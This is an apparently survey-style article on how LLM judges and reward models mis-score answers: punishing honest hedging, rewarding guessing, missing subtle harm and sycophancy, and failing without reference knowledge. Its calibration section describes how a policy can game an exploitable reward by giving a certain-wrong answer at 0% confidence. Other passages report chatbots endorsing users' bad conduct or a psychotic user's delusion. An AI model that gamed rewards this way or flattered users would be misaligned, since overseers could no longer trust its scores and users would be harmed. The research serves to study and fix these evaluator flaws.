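Experts can also disagree about how heavily to penalize an omission. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. All of them had the official marking rules and a model answer. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about whether a company was bound by its director's actions, but cited only Section 1023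 of the code, omitting Section 1023/1, the exception that decided the case.

Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The marking rules allow either, because they don't specify whether a correct answer without the decisive provision shows good reasoning or unusable reasoning. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave average marks in or near the lenient range. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but no judge was consistently as strict.

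Nearly all the judges underweight the omission by the strict examiner's standard, but most treat it about right by the other two examiners' standard. Three answers are too few to show that AI judges are generally lenient about missing law. They do show that choosing a judge by its agreement with the average expert is risky, because the judge will tend to follow the majority even where a minority of experts consider the omission disqualifying.

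## Do AI evaluators penalise honest uncertainty?

Older LLM judges often penalised honest uncertainty, and some rejected correct answers for including "I'm not sure". The strongest judges of 2026 usually pick the right answer even when it is hedged, at least on well-known facts. But a judge that ignores hedging still gives a model no reason to be honest about uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the model's score.

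### Correct answers with a hedge added

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first controlled test of how judges treat epistemic markers, which are phrases that state how sure the writer is. In the first of its two tasks, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a response, and must mark the response correct or incorrect. The 2,000 responses came from GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, and people had already labelled them right or wrong. In the second task, the judge is given a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction and must pick the correct one.

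The researchers selected the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 expressions of doubt that language models use most. GPT-4o added these to the responses, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers as correct in the first task.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
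| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

The judges had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the response was correct, so the hedge should have made no difference. Larger judges were generally less affected by hedging, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct answers once they were hedged. The effect also depended on which system's answers GPT-4o was judging, and its acceptance rate for Bing's correct answers fell by only 6.6 points.

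The choice of phrases may explain part of the effect. One hedged answer starts with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer. Most judges also accepted correct answers slightly less often when the answers expressed certainty than when they were stated plainly. Some of the confident versions are awkward, such as the claim that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

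In the second task, Llama 3 8B picked the correct response 77.0% of the time when neither response had a marker. When only the correct response was hedged, that fell to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%.

Hedging can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model's responses beat a weaker model's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's responses, they won only 22.8% of the time.

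People did much better. Nine annotators marked samples of the question-answering task and were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, though they had the reference answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite other studies which found that the raters behind preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty, and that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier tests in which reward models scored hedged statements below plain ones, and likewise suggests that the bias comes from human preference data.

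### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, ran a similar test on newer models. They took 351 pairs of responses with a known human preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse response in each pair to sound certain and toned down any confident phrasing in the better one. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

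Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini changed 10.3%, and Qwen3-8B changed 17.7%. Prometheus-7B, an older model fine-tuned for judging, changed 68.4%. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models changed 6.3% and 7.0%, compared with 21.6% for an earlier Skywork model.

These rates may be too low for the strong judges, because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs on which it no longer agreed with the human preference. This was meant to remove pairs whose content had changed in the rewrite, but it would also remove pairs in which the confident tone had misled Gemini. The test may also be milder than EMBER, because the rewrite of the better response only had to remove its confident phrasing. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer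 began with an expression of doubt.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the newest judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The wrong answers had confident phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the right ones had hedges such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

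The test didn't include a version without the added phrases, so some of the remaining mistakes may have nothing to do with tone. But adding a warning about assertive phrasing to the prompt raised the two weaker judges' scores to about 96%, which suggests that tone caused some of them. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, and a judge that can already answer a question has little need to rely on tone. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions that the judge can't answer itself.

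Invented evidence was much more persuasive than a confident tone. When the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0%.

### What a model earns by hedging

The EMBER figures for Llama 3 8B show what would happen if a judge like that supplied the reward. Suppose a policy earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts its answer, and it meets a type of question that it gets right 30% of the time. Its average reward is

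$$\text{plain: } 0.3 \times 0.950 + 0.7 \times 0.532 \approx 0.66, \qquad \text{hedged: } 0.3 \times 0.478 + 0.7 \times 0.128 \approx 0.23.$$

An honest policy would hedge here because it is usually wrong, but hedging would reduce its reward by almost two thirds. Hedging does not increase reward at any other level of accuracy either. A policy that is always wrong and never hedges gets a reward of 0.53, more than the 0.48 for one that is always right and always hedges.

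A better judge shrinks this incentive not to hedge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same policy earns a reward of 0.40 when it answers plainly and 0.30 when it hedges. With GPT-4 Turbo, it earns slightly more by hedging (0.35 against 0.32). This is only because GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers a little more often, whether they were right or wrong, so a policy trained on its rewards would learn to hedge on everything.

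If hedging did not affect a judge's rewards, training on them would neither encourage nor discourage honest hedging. To encourage honesty, the reward has to be higher for confidence when the answer is right and for doubt when it is wrong.

### Reward models that favour a high number

Models can also state their confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to such numbers by adding an instruction to state a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appending random scores to existing responses. The reward models consistently preferred a response with a score of 7 to 10 over the same response with a score of 0 to 3, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response.

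Training appears to pass this preference on to models. Models trained with human feedback gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models before that training used more of the scale. When Leng and colleagues ran the training themselves with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, it generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right.

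They proposed two repairs. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer a high score on the response that people chose and a low score on the one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

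$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

For example, when the policy's stated confidence is 90%, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains another 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

Both repairs lowered the calibration error of two models while keeping accuracy about the same. On school mathematics problems, the first repair cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points. But neither repair uses the true answers. They train the policy to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly or the human annotators prefer, so if an evaluator misses a factual error, training can reward the policy more for being confident in it.

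Rewarding confident language does not always make calibration much worse. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers and gave it a bonus for words expressing certainty. The model's calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). However, the training was short, and Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options, which could stay the same even if the model learned to sound more certain.

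### When does guessing pay?

The usual scoring rule creates its own problem, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - L(1 - p) = (1 + L)\,p - L$$

from answering. This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

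With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model should guess however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give no points for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Substituting this for $L$ in the formula gives a threshold of $t$.

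The penalty works only if the evaluator can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose Llama 3 8B is the judge again, and each rejected answer loses 1 point. The judge would accept 53.2% of the answers from a policy that is always wrong but never hedges, so the policy would earn 0.532 − 0.468 = 0.064 points on average. That is more than it would earn by abstaining, even though a policy should answer only if it is at least 50% sure.

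Telling a model that mistakes will be penalised isn't enough to make it abstain either. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, allowed them to abstain, and warned them of penalties of up to 100 points per mistake. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is over 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

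### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward. For each penalty, they trained a separate version of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

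The small penalty removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from zero to 10 removed about nine wrong answers per hundred questions but lost about 26 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for homework help.

Too large a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a version trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle. Another, trained with a penalty of 10, abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

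Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical because users differ in how much risk they accept. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed, and they traced much of the failure to GRPO, the update rule that compares several responses to the same prompt. The standard version takes the difference between each response's score and the group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The model therefore can't learn to respond to the size of the penalty.

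He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% that a user had asked for.

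### Rewarding accurate confidence, and how to game it

Abstaining throws away a guess that might have been useful. An alternative is to have the model answer every question, state its confidence and earn a reward for being well calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average if it claims certainty and 0.09 if it states 30%. In general, stating the true probability $p$ is the best policy and earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also does better by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

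On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with ordinary training). On six other datasets, ordinary training raised the calibration error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

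Small changes to the formula can make it exploitable, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the squared term to improve calibration. A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, even if it states its confidence honestly. It could score 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

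Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, creates the same opportunity. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with exploitable rewards learned to do this on some questions in practical datasets, while models trained with safe rewards did not.

They also give a recipe for safe rewards, based on the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine that a model takes the same question under every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, and answers whenever its stated confidence $c$ is above the threshold. Giving each threshold a weight $w(t)$ and adding up the points yields

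$$\text{right: } \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Any positive, continuous $w$ for which the first integral is finite makes it optimal to try one's best and report confidence honestly. With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals come to $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, the reward Damani and colleagues used. A developer who worries more about overconfidence can choose a $w$ that penalises it more heavily.

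These training methods have mostly used questions with a known answer. For an open-ended question, an evaluator would have to judge whether the response was right, and the model would learn to match its confidence to those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### When a hedge deserves a penalty

Hedging has no value in itself. If a model says "I'm not sure" before every answer, readers can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check. EMBER added hedges regardless of how likely each answer was to be right, so its hedges were uninformative in the same way. A judge asked only about correctness should still ignore them, but a judge asked about overall quality could reasonably give a lower score to an answer that expresses doubt about whether 53 is prime.

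Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking places a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. An evaluator can therefore apply a small penalty for hedging a correct answer, but it fails if it ranks a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

It can be hard to tell whether a judge penalised doubt or something that came with it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a job applicant who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively". The study suggests that the tentative phrasing may have lowered the score. But the judge gave lack of detail as its reason, and the one-sentence answer did lack detail. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for describing what reward models favour, found a preference for plain, upfront answers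 with little unnecessary commentary. That preference could lower the score of a hedged answer even if the model doesn't penalise uncertainty itself.

Some developers instruct AI evaluators to penalise hedging. A judge prompt in *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy, contains an "Anti-Hedging Override" that tells the judge to punish evasive language. The aim is to stop models from avoiding a position to please the user, but the prompt also describes a clear, justified and confident stance as always better than an overly cautious one. Kimi K2 graded its own responses in training using a rubric that discourages disclaimers and hedging. Moonshot AI's technical report on the model (2025) acknowledges that the rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

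An instruction can discourage empty hedging without rewarding bluffing. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a prompt for writing rubrics from a user's point of view treats excessive hedging as a fault, but adds that "Confident-sounding nonsense is WORSE than an honest 'I'm not sure.'"

Rewards for hedging can also be excessive. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to insert a marker when it was unsure and tried two sets of rewards.

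| | Early rewards | Final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no marker | +5 | +5 |
| Right, with marker | +1 | +3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong answers with a marker | 61% | 76% |
| Right answers with a marker | about 16% | about 36% |

With the early rewards, using the uncertainty marker raises the model's expected reward only when the model has less than a 20% chance of being right. With the final rewards, that threshold rises to about 57%, so the researchers added a separate penalty for overusing the marker. The model then flagged more of its mistakes, but it also marked more than a third of its correct answers as uncertain.

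## Do AI evaluators recognise subtle harm?

AI evaluators are fairly good at recognising overt harm, such as help with violence. They are much less reliable on subtle harm, where a response is polite and fluent but still leaves the user worse off. The judges in *JudgeProfile* weighted harmfulness heavily when they detected it, so their verdicts on harmful responses depended largely on whether they noticed the harm.

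A response can be harmful without containing an obviously dangerous phrase, because the harm can depend on who is asking and on what the response leaves out. For example, a response might recommend shares to a retiree who needs her savings next year, or predict a user's credit score without warning that the figure is a guess. In one study of psychosis, a user described green shadows that were plotting to kill them, and Llama 3.1 suggested creating a protective barrier. In another study, an AI counsellor told a client who kept losing jobs to ask himself whether he was really making an effort.

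### Violence and regulated advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares the two kinds of harm directly. GPT-4o Mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, both in English and in translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The table shows how closely the judges agreed on the English responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

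| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The gap on safety appeared in every language. Agreement was slightly below zero for advice and between 0.42 and 0.61 for violence.

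Raw agreement on the safety of the English advice was much higher, at 74%, but agreement can be about that high even when no two judges ever flag the same response. Suppose five judges passed every response and a sixth flagged 80% of them. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges would always agree and the other five would agree 20% of the time, for an average of 73%. Among the actual judges, only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The low score may therefore mostly reflect a dispute over whether chatbots should give such advice at all.

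The study had no expert labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy, but some verdicts were clearly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi for lacking warnings, although neither version had any. It also failed to report missing disclaimers in responses that predicted credit scores or decided visa extensions, even though one of the six questions was about warnings. In several other cases, it described a safety problem when answering a different question but still labelled the response safe.

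Rewording the advice in English changed some verdicts too. Gemini gave the same safety verdict to different versions of a response only 77.9% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts could be justified, because the researchers made some versions more enthusiastic and others more cautious, and cautious advice may be safer.

### Responses that sound safe

Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, and some AI judges seem to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 older judges on responses to 576 prompts about risks such as misinformation and self-harm. In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that was identical except for an apology at the start. The judges should have called a tie, but the apologetic copy's share of wins exceeded the original's by up to 98 percentage points,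 so in the most extreme case it won almost every comparison.

An apology matters much less when the two responses differ in other ways. In the second test, adding the apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate against another model by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. The apology barely changed Command R Plus's judgements, while Command R more often chose responses without it.

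The third test compared the judges with the majority vote of three trained annotators. Overall agreement was between 62% and 71%, but it was below 60% for every judge on self-harm. The annotators had detailed safety training that the judges' prompts did not include, so the two groups may have applied different standards.

Other stylistic changes can also make a judge miss harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changes of style alone raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 0.24.

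### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

Whether a response is harmful can depend on the setting, so developers often put their own definition of safety in the judge's prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would apply such definitions to users' requests. Under one altered definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

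On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered definitions should have changed over 15% of the judges' verdicts, but they changed only about 5% on average. Including the ordinary definition in the prompt made little difference to accuracy, so the judges seem to rely mainly on a standard they learned in training.

The judges could apparently interpret the altered definitions. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges followed the same definitions more than twice as well. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still labelled 15% to 45% of harmful examples unsafe, although the rule made them safe.

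Ignoring a definition is sometimes desirable, since a judge that won't treat all self-harm content as safe is harder to misuse. But the same rigidity could be a problem for a clinic or bank with good reasons for its own rules.

Judges can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded but keeps the same meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), rewording safety policies in this way changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when a judge is run again. Between 18% and 43% of all the changes were on unambiguous cases.

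### Comparisons with clinicians

AI evaluators can overrate mental health responses that are warm but fail the user. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 chatbot messages on qualities such as empathy and crisis handling. They then compared the judges' scores for 173 of the messages with a psychologist's. The rubric capped empathy at 3 out of 5 if the warmth was only for show, but in the largest disagreements the judges gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow messages that the psychologist scored 1 or 2.

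The judges also differed in how often they gave a failing score. The table shows the share of relevant messages that each judge failed.

| | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm. The chatbot's reply was warm, but it provided no crisis resources and did not involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave it 5 out of 5 for both crisis handling and empathy. On average, Gemini scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, though this is based on only about 11 messages.

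The judges were much better at recognising that a crisis existed. Their agreement on this yes-or-no question was 0.80, compared with 0.24 for empathy. The evidence on accuracy is limited because it depends on one psychologist, who helped design the rubric and said he tends to be lenient about medical advice. Keeman and Keeman also built a competing judge, which they recommend in the same paper.

Clinicians can miss subtle harm too. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) classifies harmful replies from AI counsellors by the type of harm and the counsellor's role in it. Trained clinicians agreed least about replies that contributed to harm indirectly. In one example, a client claims that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor answers that some people do prefer natural approaches. In another, a client admits to skipping classes, and the counsellor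 asks whether someone who wants to be a lawyer should behave like that. The annotators did not at first recognise this kind of question as blame.

The study's LLM judge, GPT-4o Mini, received a definition, an example and a severity scale for the specific harm it was checking for. In a test on 100 dialogues, it flagged 91.5% of those that one expert considered harmful and 94.0% of those that the other did. But its chance-corrected agreement with the two experts was only 0.33 and 0.39, because it also flagged many dialogues they considered harmless. The published rates imply that it flagged 5 of 9 such dialogues for the first expert and 14 of 23 for the second. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o Mini about whether a reply was harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on which model had written the reply.

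AI judges did better with more concrete questions. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the human consensus was 0.75, close to the 0.80 between the two human raters.

Gemini agreed perfectly with the consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. Judges usually miss omissions, but here the question specified which omission to look for. Agreement was much lower on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, at 0.34 for the majority vote of three judges. That question requires more interpretation because a judge has to decide when sympathetic engagement becomes support for a false belief. The study covered only 64 replies, and its human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical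 training, so it is weaker evidence that judges can match clinicians.

### Advice that pleases the user

Some advice is harmful because it is too agreeable. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Ordinary sycophancy tests check whether a model accepts a user's false claim. In personal advice, there is often no claim to check, but a reply can still endorse bad conduct or leave a harmful assumption unchallenged.

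One Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment said yes, because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said no and praised the user's intention to clean up. Across eight models, replies endorsed the user's conduct in 42% of the cases where the top comment said the user was in the wrong. The top comment is an imperfect standard, but a difference this large suggests the models were too reluctant to criticise users.

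Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward this behaviour, so a reward model trained on them could learn to prefer the agreeable reply without detecting any harm. But judges can detect at least some forms of social sycophancy when asked about them directly. GPT-4o answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply accepted the user's assumptions, and matched the majority of three annotators at least 83% of the time. Judging whether these features are harmful is harder than detecting them, because comfort and agreement are often appropriate.

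### How much of the error is a dispute between experts?

Experts disagree about subtle harm, so a judge that differs from one expert is not necessarily wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. They used the same rubric, but their agreement on the eight factors was only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be most serious.

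The psychiatrists' ratings differed systematically, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held, so an evaluator could match the average closely and still make decisions that each psychiatrist would reject.

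More specific questions may reduce the disagreement, as the 0.80 agreement in the psychosis study suggests, but they don't establish which standard is right. Reese and colleagues' questions count any challenge to a delusion as a fault, yet the clinical guidelines the researchers cite encourage therapists to help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. A judge could apply these questions correctly and still penalise a reply that some clinicians would consider good.

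Disagreement over standards can't explain every error. An evaluator is inconsistent under any standard if it gives opposite verdicts on the same response in English and Hindi and cites the lack of a warning as the reason for both. Passing a response after identifying a serious safety problem in it is also hard to defend.

Flagging harmless responses is also an error, but how much it matters depends on how the evaluator is used. In Keeman and Keeman's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 15 crisis alarms that the psychologist did not and missed only two that he raised. That may be a good balance if each alarm only prompts a person to check the conversation. If the evaluator instead blocks the response automatically, a false alarm could deprive someone of useful help.

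## Why do the blind spots arise, and do stronger evaluators lose them?

An evaluator may miss flaws because it lacks the knowledge to check a response, because it learned from people who overlook the same flaws, or because it keeps the biases of its underlying language model. Omissions are also hard to catch because a missing fact leaves no text to check. Experiments clearly show that a lack of knowledge causes errors, but the evidence for the other causes is less direct. Stronger evaluators make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones as each other, and they can still reach the wrong verdict after finding the right evidence.

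### A judge can't check what it doesn't know

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how missing knowledge affects AI judges. The researchers asked finance professionals to write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and took another 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself.

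The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the experts about which of two responses was correct, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
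| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. That gap alone doesn't prove that knowledge matters, because those questions may also be harder to mark for other reasons. The human-written reference is better evidence because it changed only the information in the prompt. It raised GPT-4o's agreement on questions the model had got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83.

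The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Wrong references are common enough to matter. GPT-4 wrote the references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to apply a reference that conflicted with their own knowledge. This gives some protection against a wrong reference, but it could also lead a judge with a false belief to reject a correct one.

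If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it will accept that answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models, presumably because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

Krumdick and colleagues tested judges from 2024, but Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in judges from 2026. Without the source, the most capable of the 2026 judges was worse at finding errors than a mid-tier judge that had the source.

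### People overlook confident errors too

Reward models learn from human preferences, and people also give factual errors too little weight. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers mark 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten types of error. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

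Even this understates the problem, because the crowd workers missed many errors. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowd | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
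|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing for, and their sample was small (24.6% is about 14 of 57 texts), but neither problem is likely to explain an elevenfold difference.

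Evaluators' effort may matter as much as tone. Crowd workers were told to look facts up, but judging by the pay rates, they probably spent about three minutes on each pair of texts. They also showed a halo effect, marking a response as less factual when it belonged to a different question, although an off-topic response can be entirely true.

These results show a bias in people, but not whether evaluators get their own bias from people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asserts but does not show that judges fine-tuned on human labels inevitably inherit the labellers' biases. The best evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found a preference for jargon in reward models' training data and reduced the models' own preference by adding pairs that penalised it. Training data can therefore change what an evaluator rewards. For factual errors, a direct test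 would be to train one reward model on crowd workers' choices and another on experts' choices about the same responses, but none of these studies did that.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

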